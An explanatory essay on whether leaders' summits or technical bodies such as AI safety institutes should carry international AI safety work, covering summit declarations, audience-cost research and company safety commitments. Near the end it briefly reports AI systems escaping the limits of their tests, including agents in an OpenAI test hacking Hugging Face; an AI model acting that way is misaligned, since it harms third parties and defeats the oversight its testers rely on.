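# Heads of government or technical bodies: who should handle international AI safety

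## What leaders' summits and technical bodies are, and what is disputed

Governments cooperate on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at two levels. Since November 2023, presidents and prime ministers have met at a series of AI summits, where they issue joint declarations and announce new initiatives. Separately, government officials and scientists test AI models, compare their methods and write guidance. Many work in AI safety or security institutes, public offices that a handful of countries created around the time of the first summit or soon after.

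People who follow international AI safety disagree about what heads of government and technical bodies can each deliver, and so about which should handle the most important tasks. Some argue that only heads of government can make promises that require sacrifice, or act in an emergency. Others argue that technical bodies do steadier work because shifts in attention and party conflict affect them less. Hardly anyone proposes abolishing either.

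### How a leaders' summit works

A head of government is the president, prime minister or chancellor who directs a country's executive. At a leaders' summit, heads of government take part in person or by video and issue statements in their own names. The AI summits have no founding treaty or fixed membership, and the host government sets the guest list and agenda. At the first two summits, ministers from all the invited governments met on one day and a smaller group of leaders met on another, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford.

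Some governments send less senior officials to the summits. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the presidents of Switzerland and Brazil attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but a vice minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The Swiss Government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) mentions talks there with the prime minister of Finland and the deputy prime minister of Britain. Velasco and colleagues consider this unevenness a weakness because it can cause tension and suggests that some governments care less than others. They point out that the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC set clear expectations that heads of state will attend.

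Leaders do little of the preparation for a summit. Each relies on officials in several ministries and on a sherpa, a personal representative who prepares the summit and negotiates its outcome. Much of the work is finished before the leaders arrive. The member governments of the European Union (EU) finished approving the statement for the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). For the next summit, in Geneva, the Swiss Federal Council, the country's executive, announced in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, would coordinate the preparations, with the ministry for environment, transport, energy and communications in the lead. Officials and experts therefore do much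 of the work for summits as well as in technical bodies. A summit adds the leaders' endorsement of the result, and the dispute is largely about how much that endorsement matters.

### What a declaration binds anyone to

A summit declaration is a political statement that, unlike a treaty, creates no obligation under international law. Parliaments do not ratify it, courts do not enforce it, and a government that ignores it faces no predetermined penalty.

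The wording of the summit texts reflects this. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the British government, the signatories mostly "affirm", "recognise" and "welcome". Their firmest sentence on the most capable models is a resolution to cooperate in order "to identify, understand and as appropriate act". A day later the leaders' session produced *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement (the host's summary of what participants agreed), in which governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in public testing of AI models. EU governments approved the Paris statement as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

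Declarations can still be useful. Governments sometimes pair them with concrete action, as Britain did when it used the Bletchley leaders' session to launch its AI Safety Institute. A leader who breaks a public promise may also lose political support at home or among other leaders. But a declaration's force is purely political, so it depends on someone noticing a breach and caring about it.

### The summits so far

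The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, issued a declaration warning that frontier models (the most capable of their time) could cause catastrophic harm. A smaller group, made up of ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies but not China, discussed safety testing.

South Korea and Britain jointly ran the Seoul summit of May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session, according to the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme. AI companies from several continents, including one from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about managing severe risks.

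The organisers of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, widened both the guest list and the subject, and participants came from more than 100 countries. According to the Indian newspaper The Tribune, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union backed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign.

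Both returned at New Delhi in February 2026, where 90 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration mainly about access to AI, skills and economic growth. The Indian government also announced voluntary company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The broadcaster Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028.

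### The institutes and their Network

A technical body is an organisation of officials or scientists that tests, measures, advises or sets standards but does not make political decisions. In AI, the main examples are the national safety and security institutes. Their staff test frontier models, ideally both before and after release. They check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems, and whether it might escape human oversight. The British and American governments announced the first two institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit.

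In an annex to their Seoul declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Australian government, 2024). Six months later, on 21 November 2024, officials met in San Francisco and founded such a network. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as "technical organisations" and lists four areas of work: research, testing, shared guidance on how to read test results, and bringing in countries with less capacity. Each area is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

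The Network does not regulate AI. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, stop a release or bind a member government. An institute with a purely technical mandate can warn its ministers that a model looks dangerous, but the ministers decide what to do. The European AI Office, which acts for the EU in the Network, helps enforce the EU's AI Act, but those powers come from EU law, and other members do not gain similar ones by joining.

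The Network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain has become its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) listed the same ten as at the founding. This is some evidence that the Network is durable, though it shows little about how much work the members do.

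China has never belonged to the Network, but a summit host can invite it. This difference matters for proposals that the Network take over the summits' work. Velasco and colleagues warned that China might feel shut out if the summits came to rely heavily on the Network.

### Why some people wanted safety work to leave the summits

The scope of the summits grew with each meeting. Bletchley dealt with the safety of advanced AI. The Seoul hosts added innovation and inclusivity, and the French organisers planned five workstreams for Paris, with safety as part of one of them. Velasco argued in *The AI Summit Series*, an essay from before the Paris meeting, that senior people cannot engage deeply with several workstreams in one short meeting. She added that they also have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several United Nations events to attend, and will drop a summit that offers them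 nothing distinct. She proposed narrowing the summits again and tying their agenda closely to the work of the institutes.

The criticism became harsher after Paris. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had almost entirely removed risk from the programme. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published the commentary in 2025, but the views are his own. He said that groups wanting to present new security threats or company safety frameworks hired hotel rooms elsewhere in the city, and that discussion of the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment governments commissioned at Bletchley, was moved to a back room. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

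Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that nobody should try to steer the following summit back to Bletchley's aims. He argued that putting extreme risk, economic growth and social inclusion on one agenda would confuse issues that people understand better separately, set the groups behind them against one another, and produce a weak text. Safety and security, he thought, needed "their own dedicated processes", with technical and security experts close at hand. Political scientists call this venue shifting, which means moving an issue from one forum to another in the hope of a better result.

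The New Delhi Declaration gives some support to his forecast. It does not contain the word "safety", and its short passage on "secure and trusted AI" commits governments to nothing specific about frontier models. But the Indian hosts got the United States, Britain and China to endorse a single text, which no group of technical experts could have arranged, though the value of that depends on what a summit is meant to achieve.

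### Depoliticization

The proposal draws on an older idea, depoliticization, which means moving a matter out of the direct control of elected politicians or presenting it as technical. The political scientist Peter Burnham, in *New Labour and the Politics of Depoliticisation* (2001), defined it as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". A standard example is the British government's 1997 decision to let the Bank of England set interest rates. Ministers still chose the inflation target, so they kept a good deal of control, but they no longer took the blame for each rise in mortgage costs. Burnham saw depoliticization as a way of governing and did not think that politicians who used it had given up power.

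In *Depoliticisation* (2006), Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller distinguished three tactics that politicians use to this end. Politicians can delegate decisions to an arm's-length body, as with the central bank. They can adopt a rule that settles future cases, such as a fixed exchange rate or a limit on public borrowing. Or they can try to persuade people that a matter is not open to political choice, for instance by arguing that global markets leave a government no alternative.

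All three have counterparts in AI. An institute that tests models is a case of delegation. The risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul planned to identify would be a form of reliance on rules. If governments agreed beforehand what must happen when a model crosses a threshold, no minister would have to make an unpopular decision about a particular company. Persuasion is harder to spot. An official's description of the work as measurement science may be accurate, but it also draws attention away from the question of how much risk a society should accept, which measurement cannot answer.

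Flinders and Buller were sceptical of the word "depoliticisation" because the politics remains. Someone still writes the mandate, chooses the rule and pays the staff. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's arguments for a separate safety process is that a narrow focus on the most advanced models would threaten Vance's policy less than broad regulation would, and so would win American support more easily. That may well be right, but this argument for keeping politics out of the process is itself a political calculation.

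### The case for leaders and the case for technical bodies

The case for leaders begins with the disputes that almost any serious safety measure causes between ministries. Delaying a model hurts the industry ministry's plans, and sharing test results abroad worries the intelligence services. The director of an institute cannot settle such disputes, and one minister usually cannot overrule another, but the head of government can. A head of government can also order several agencies to act within hours and call a foreign counterpart with similar authority. Leaders stake their own reputations on the promises they make in public.

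Velasco and colleagues come closest to this position in the AI literature, at least on promises. They credit the early summits with the Bletchley Declaration, the company commitments and the scientific report. They suggest that when a host's leader takes a visible part, the summit gains prestige, which sherpas can use to draw commitments out of other participants. Companies also give safety a higher priority, and their internal safety teams gain influence. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The memo is a policy briefing, informed by a workshop that included organisers of earlier summits, and it does not compare the results with what ministers or officials might have obtained alone. Velasco and colleagues also allow that the success may have owed much to the determination of particular leaders in Britain and France, which would be a weakness in a series that changes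 host each time.

The original memo recommends that ministers and technical experts meet between the annual summits, so that the work is not left to leaders alone. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update to the memo, repeats this advice so that growing public engagement does not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI. Thirty people signed the original memo, which notes that they need not agree with every recommendation.

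One argument for technical bodies is that finding out whether a model is dangerous takes repeated tests by people who stay in their jobs, understand earlier results and are trusted by the companies whose models they examine. A summit lasts two days, and the next host may want to discuss something else. Technical staff can also keep working when some governments refuse to sign a joint communiqué, as happened in Paris.

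In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system. The new board would draw on national regulators and standard-setters to prevent AI crises or respond to them. This directly challenges the case for leaders, because it gives technocrats a central role in emergencies, when heads of government are supposed to be indispensable. Yet Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted the United States and China to negotiate limits on AI, much as the superpowers once did on nuclear weapons, and only political leaders could conclude such an agreement. G20 leaders also created the Financial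 Stability Board itself, in 2009.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also takes a mixed position. In the RUSI commentary, he praises France and Britain for bringing the Americans and the Chinese to their summits and asks governments to agree on red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross. Technical experts can propose red lines but have no authority to commit a state to them.

Comparing the claims behind the arguments is more useful than sorting the authors into camps, because they do not divide neatly. The case for leaders requires that breaking a head of government's promise has more serious consequences than breaking an agency's, and that leaders have made promises on AI that involve a real sacrifice. It also rests on the claim that, in an emergency, officials would lack the authority to respond, or would respond too slowly, unless a leader stepped in. Those who favour technical bodies claim that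 such bodies survive and keep producing useful work as leaders' attention comes and goes, and that party conflict affects an institute less than a summit. If a new government closed its predecessor's institute or changed its mission, that would be strong evidence against the claim about party conflict.

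## Why a leader's promise can cost more to break

No court enforces a summit declaration, so governments that receive a promise have to judge for themselves whether the other side can keep it, and whether it will still want to when doing so becomes a burden. Supporters of leaders' summits think a head of government's promise is more credible than an official's, because leaders have the authority to carry it out and lose more if they break it. The evidence that leaders have more authority is fairly strong, but the evidence that anyone punishes them for breaking a promise is mixed.

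### The authority to deliver

A head of government can settle disputes between ministries, move money in the budget, and put a treaty or a bill before parliament. A government might need all of these powers to keep a promise that no company on its territory will release a frontier model that has failed an agreed safety test. A prime minister in a coalition may need another party's consent, and an American president needs Congress to approve spending, but heads of government still have much more power than the head of an agency.

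Leaders can also trade a concession on one subject for one on another, which a specialist negotiator can rarely do. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes such a trade at the Bonn economic summit of 1978. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to stimulate his country's economy with measures worth 1 percent of national product, and the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. In return, President Jimmy Carter promised to end price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. The others wanted this because the United States was importing so much oil. The governments carried out nearly the whole package.

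The finance ministries of Germany and Japan had opposed the stimulus. Officials in the German chancellor's office and economics ministry privately wanted it, but had little hope of overcoming the finance ministry, the central bank and a coalition partner. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and, according to Putnam, let the other leaders push him into a policy he favoured. Japan's trade ministry and its allies used American pressure in much the same way.

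Putnam thought the governments would very probably not have adopted these policies, at least on the same scale and timetable, without the summit agreement. But he also found that the agreement was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what other governments were demanding. If AI is similar, a summit could help a science or security ministry that is arguing for safety testing and losing. It would probably do little in a government where nobody was arguing for it.

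### The negotiation at home

Putnam described such bargaining as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators from different countries reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator has to win approval for it at home. Putnam called this approval ratification, and used the word for both formal votes, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the United States Senate, and the informal consent of ministries, industries, trade unions or the public. A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would win approval there. Negotiators can succeed only if their countries' win-sets overlap, so an agreement becomes more likely as each win-set grows.

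Even a sincere leader can fail to keep a promise. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to cheat, from involuntary defection, in which the negotiator cannot get the agreement approved at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. The Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato could not keep a promise he had made to President Nixon about textiles. In the mid-1980s the German government held back from economic coordination partly because it doubted that President Reagan, however sincere, could get a promised cut in the budget deficit through the American political system.

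A leader who faces tight political constraints at home sometimes gets better terms. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty. But the same constraints also make the leader's final promise less certain.

At Bonn, the negotiators seem to have worried more about what each leader could deliver than about cheating. According to Putnam, they assumed that a leader would keep a promise that was clear and within the leader's power. By that standard, a head of government's promise is not always more dependable than an official's. A regulator that already has the legal power to stop a release could make a more dependable promise than a president who needs a new law to hold back dangerous models.

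### Tying hands and sinking costs

A leader who has the authority to keep a promise may still prefer to break it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can persuade other governments that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, the political penalty they will suffer at home if they do not follow through. Or they can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops.

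Tying hands changes what a leader will want to do later by raising the penalty for breaking the promise. Sinking costs means spending money that is gone whether or not the leader keeps the promise, but the spending can show other governments what the leader intends. Suppose a sincere government expects to gain 6 units of benefit from being believed, because cooperation will last, while a government that plans to break its promise expects to gain only 2 before the others find out. If each must first spend 3, only the sincere government comes out ahead, so its partners can tell the two apart. If each had to spend only 1, both would do so, and their partners would learn nothing.

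The Bonn agreement included a price paid in advance. Germany and Japan irreversibly enacted the stimulus they had promised more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and nearly two years before his decision took effect. This fits Fearon's definition only loosely, because the stimulus was the promised action itself and not a separate sign of good faith. Carter then had what he wanted and a strong temptation to do nothing. His closest political aides opposed lifting the price controls and won a delay. Carter chose to raise American prices gradually to world levels by October 1981, after the next presidential election. Yet almost nobody in the administration, on either side, dismissed the Bonn pledge as irrelevant. Putnam's explanation is that breaking it would have been very damaging politically and diplomatically.

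Some actions both tie a government's hands and sink costs. Mobilising an army costs money whatever happens, and it also raises the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) combines both effects in a formal model and finds that bluffing becomes possible, which models with only one of the effects had ruled out. A government that builds a laboratory for testing AI similarly spends money up front and makes a later promise to test models cheaper to keep. Other governments would be right to find this reassuring, though it would not prove that the government would act on a bad test result.

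Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied Fearon's distinction to these institutions, which can commit a government or signal its intentions. Membership does little of either when an institution is easy to join and leave.

Officials can use the same methods on a smaller scale. Few voters know who runs their country's AI institute, so a director who breaks a promise to foreign colleagues mainly loses those colleagues' trust. That may matter a great deal to someone who must work with them for years, but it will not decide an election. A director can also spend the institute's budget in advance, but a head of government can commit far more money.

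### A worked example

A simple model shows how much the size of the penalty could matter. Let *k* be the net burden on a government of keeping a promise, and let *a* be the penalty for breaking it. The person in charge keeps the promise when *k* is smaller than *a*. Nobody knows *k* when the promise is made, but it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

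If a head of government would lose 8 by breaking the promise, the leader keeps it whenever *k* is below 8, which happens 80% of the time. An official who would lose 2 from the same breach keeps the promise 20% of the time.

Leaders also leave office. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a successor will have to decide whether to keep the promise, and that the successor would pay a penalty of only 3, because voters do not blame a new leader much for dropping an old leader's pledge. The chance that the government keeps the promise is then:

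(0.7 × 80%) + (0.3 × 30%) = 65%

The leader still does much better than the official, but has lost a good part of the advantage. The calculation also favors the leader by assuming that the official stays in the job.

The range of possible costs of keeping a promise matters as much as the penalty for breaking it. If the cost could never exceed 2, the official would keep the promise practically every time and a leader's signature would add nothing. This is probably true of many agreements to compare test methods. If the cost could be anything from 0 to 100, the leader would keep the promise 8% of the time and the official 2%, and a sensible partner would rely on neither. A leader's personal stake matters most between these extremes, when a promise is costly enough for officials to abandon it but not so costly that a leader would rather take the blame.

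### Do voters punish a broken word?

Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who expect punishment for an empty threat will avoid making one, which leaves historians few cases of punishment to study. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments in public opinion surveys. Respondents read about an invented international crisis. In one version their leader stayed out of it, and in another the leader made a threat and then backed down. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so a difference in approval between the groups could be attributed to the leader's behaviour.

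Tomz found that people disapproved more of the leader who had backed down, under a wide range of conditions. Their disapproval was greater when the leader had made a show of force than when he had made only a verbal threat. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011), a study otherwise critical of the theory, reports that respondents who disapproved tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence.

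Later researchers repeated this kind of experiment in seven democracies: Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* gives results for 14,183 respondents, who rated a leader on a seven-point scale. An empty threat lowered the average rating by 0.66 points compared with making no threat. The fall was smallest in India (0.29 points) and largest in Germany (0.91). The study was modelled on an earlier American experiment, which found a fall of 1.36 points among 451 people. The effect appears to be real and widespread, but smaller than that experiment suggested.

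These results are weaker evidence about promises than they may seem. People who dislike an empty threat may object both to the belligerence of making it and to the leader's failure to carry it out. Comparing a leader who made an empty threat with one who stayed out of the crisis measures both reactions together. When the researchers tried to separate them, the results varied more between countries. A leader who breaks a promise to cooperate on AI safety would be criticized only for inconsistency, so the penalty could be smaller.

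The effect of the penalty also depends on what the leader weighs it against. Trager pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz had shown that audience costs exist but had not compared them with the costs of going to war. In the terms of the worked example, Tomz measured something like *a* but not *k*. The prospect of losing two thirds of a point of approval might be enough to make a leader fund a testing programme, but the same leader might accept that loss to avoid a fight with the country's largest technology company.

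### What happened in real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in international crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They chose cases where these costs should have been easy to find, because leaders had made fairly clear threats and the public was paying attention. In these cases, no public that had opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. People cared more about whether they liked the policy than about whether the leader had been consistent.

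Another reason was that leaders rarely made threats that committed them to a specific action. They usually left the timing, the response or the trigger unclear, so they could later say that the threat did not apply or a milder step had fulfilled it. Fearon acknowledged that leaders often make ambiguous statements and then back down, which his model does not predict.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 illustrates both points. In September, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba. When American intelligence found the missiles, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, observed that the government had said it would act but had not said how, so a naval blockade could count as keeping Kennedy's word. Kennedy feared punishment at home, and told his brother Robert that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing.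 But about 70% of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba before the missiles were discovered, so a weak response would have hurt him whether or not he had given a warning. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seems to have paid little attention to the domestic pressure that was supposed to make Kennedy's threat believable.

Snyder and Borghard also doubted that survey results carry over to politics, because an experiment draws respondents' attention to the broken threat and real news coverage may not. They cited another survey experiment in which audience costs fell sharply when a president could point to new information as the reason for backing down. A government could easily find such an excuse in AI by saying that models, tests or foreign competitors had changed since it made the promise.

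Their evidence does not settle the matter for AI, because they studied only threats, mostly in crises where war was possible. Leaders did make promises at Bonn, and the fear of breaking his word apparently influenced one president. But Putnam chose Bonn as the clearest success among the economic summits, so it shows what a summit can achieve but is weak evidence of what summits usually achieve. The more troubling finding for supporters of leaders' summits is that leaders avoid clear commitments. A heavy penalty for breaking a promise makes it more reliable once given, but also gives leaders a good reason to make vaguer promises.

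### Leaders who do not face elections

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as high as those of democracies. If she is right, a Chinese promise on AI is not worth less than an American one just because China's leaders don't answer to voters. A dictator with no voters to fear may still depend on senior party members or generals, who can remove him, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964. A ruler who personally controls the security services and everyone's careers is much safer from removal, and can break a promise with less risk.

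A leader's promise will also persuade other governments only if they can see the danger the leader faces in breaking it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this with 1,404 Americans. Participants read about an invented country in dispute with the United States over a military base. In some versions, its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing; in others, the leader made no threat. Participants then predicted how the country's people would judge their leader. The share expecting approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The fall was 27.1 points when the country was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant.

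This suggests that outsiders do not automatically dismiss an autocrat's word. But the participants were members of the public reading a short description, and even an experienced leader can misread a foreign country's politics, as Khrushchev did in 1962. Takei and colleagues also cite experiments in China and Russia that found signs of audience costs there. Like most of the research, those experiments concern what happens after threats, and a ruling party might react differently to a broken promise about AI testing.

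### When a leader's promise is worth more

A leader is penalised for breaking a promise only if someone notices. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, argued that audience costs depend on whether citizens can find out how good a policy is, either from politicians or from the media. But politicians have their own reasons to mislead, and the media can be inaccurate or biased. The problem is harder with AI because most voters could not tell whether a company's model had passed a demanding safety test or an easy one. They would need an opposition party, a journalist or an independent tester to tell them.

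The wording of the promise matters for the same reason. In the worked example, the penalty for a breach was 8 for the leader and 2 for the official, assuming everyone would recognise it. If the text is so vague that there is only a one-in-ten chance anyone could prove a breach, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 for the leader and 0.2 for the official. The leader then keeps the promise 8% of the time and the official 2%. Before allowing for a successor, this reduces the leader's advantage from 60 percentage points to 6.

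The claim that leaders make stronger commitments is most convincing when a leader promises to do something specific by a certain date, has the power to do it, and outsiders can check whether it was done. A promise to withhold public contracts, starting next January, from any company that refuses testing could meet this standard in many countries. If the leader may soon leave office, writing the promise into law or delegating the decision to a body that a successor cannot easily overrule also helps. A pledge to cooperate "as appropriate", of the kind found in AI declarations so far, is so vague that critics can almost never show it was broken, so a prime minister can ignore it nearly as easily as an official can.

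## What heads of government have promised on AI and what was done

Few of the promises that leaders have made or collected on AI are specific, dated and open to outside checks, and most of the promises that meet all three criteria came from companies. Governments have funded institutes, but none of the texts discussed here requires a government to hold back a model built on its own territory.

### Bletchley and the first institutes

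Two results of the Bletchley summit have lasted: the first AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report.

In April 2023, before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak's government set aside an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, and at the summit it turned the taskforce into Britain's AI Safety Institute. In Fearon's terms this was closer to sinking costs than to tying hands, because Britain had put up the money before any other country signed anything. On the day the summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the United States would have its own institute, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Commerce Department placed the American institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. Japan opened its institute in February 2024.

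The declaration deserves little credit for the British funding or the American order, since both came first. The summit did give ministries a deadline for having something to announce, and it gave other governments a model to copy. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the general alarm about AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which might have led to similar offices anyway.

Governments kept their promise to produce a scientific report. They asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and his team delivered an interim version for the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The promise required little of them, as Britain supplied the secretariat and other countries nominated experts.

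The plan to test models before their release went less well at first. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given the British institute any access to models before release. The leaders had announced the principle at Bletchley, but a technical body had to obtain the access, which improved after officials negotiated with each company. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and by the end of the year the two institutes had tested a new model from each company before its release.

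### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework describes the severe risks the company's models might create, the threshold at which a risk would become intolerable, and the safeguards that would keep the models below that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep it below the threshold.

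As written, this promise was more demanding than any that governments had made, because a company whose model crossed its threshold might have to give up a valuable product. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, so it can weaken its promise by revising the threshold.

Publication is the easiest part to check because it had a deadline. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. All were among the twenty signatories, so 60% had kept their promise to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first versions before the Seoul summit, so at most nine of the twelve policies could have resulted from it.

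Some companies met the deadline in name only. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft that covered future models and said it would finish the document within three months. It missed that date and published a final version in August 2025. The same month, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but had not published detailed safety information until weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The dispute was hard to settle because the companies had promised transparency without agreeing how soon after a release they had to publish anything.

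Two leading companies have since loosened the parts of their policies that could put them at the greatest disadvantage. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to stop training a model if its safety measures were inadequate, whatever competitors did. It's arguable whether either change broke the Seoul promise, which allows companies to revise their frameworks. But both fit the simple model of commitment. As competition intensified, keeping the promise put companies at a greater disadvantage, while the penalty for weakening it stayed small.

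Lawmakers have made part of the promise harder to abandon. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework as a way of complying with the AI Act. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish one and follow it. The laws added penalties, though the Seoul text may have helped by giving legislators a format the industry had already accepted.

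### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. The two countries' leaders had not jointly stated such a limit before.

The promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control required almost no change from the United States, which had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 review of nuclear forces. Britain and France had made similar statements. For China it was a new public position, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether it ruled out anything the armed forces wanted. The two leaders did not define human control, so the wording might allow an AI system to recommend a target and leave an officer a minute to approve it.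 They also did not arrange inspections or create a channel for reporting incidents.

Few later actions can be traced to the statement. The US Congress wrote a similar principle into its annual defence law in December 2024, but members had been proposing such rules since 2023. Biden left office two months after the meeting.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence in the record that leaders are needed. In May 2024 an American arms control official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western position, and American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva the same month. Neither step produced a joint statement on nuclear weapons, but the two presidents issued one six months later. This doesn't prove that officials couldn't have agreed it themselves, because their talks may have prepared the text. But a Chinese official has no authority to announce limits on nuclear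 command, and an American official's word would carry little weight without the president's backing.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Leaders returned to AI safety in the autumn of 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems escaped the limits of their tests. That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounted the incident for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank. On 21 September, as the United Nations (UN) General Assembly opened its main week, Norway and Finland led a group of governments in issuing a short appeal.

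The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
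3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Twenty-two people signed it, representing the European Commission and twenty countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (whose president and prime minister both signed), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among them, and France's absence made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

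The appeal contains no dates and doesn't bind the people who signed it, although the news agency AFP described it as a demand for "binding safety measures" in a report that The Jakarta Post ran as *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, but a company, unlike a government, can't make a test mandatory for its competitors. None of the twenty governments promised to pass a law requiring such tests, and the request to the UN is only to "explore" an institution.

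Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' concern and said the urgency required practical solutions. He wanted each country to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for serious harm, halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from its market. A government could adopt most of these measures alone, through ordinary legislation. The Call's signatories had the authority to promise any of them at home but promised none, which is a fair measure of how little they committed to by signing.

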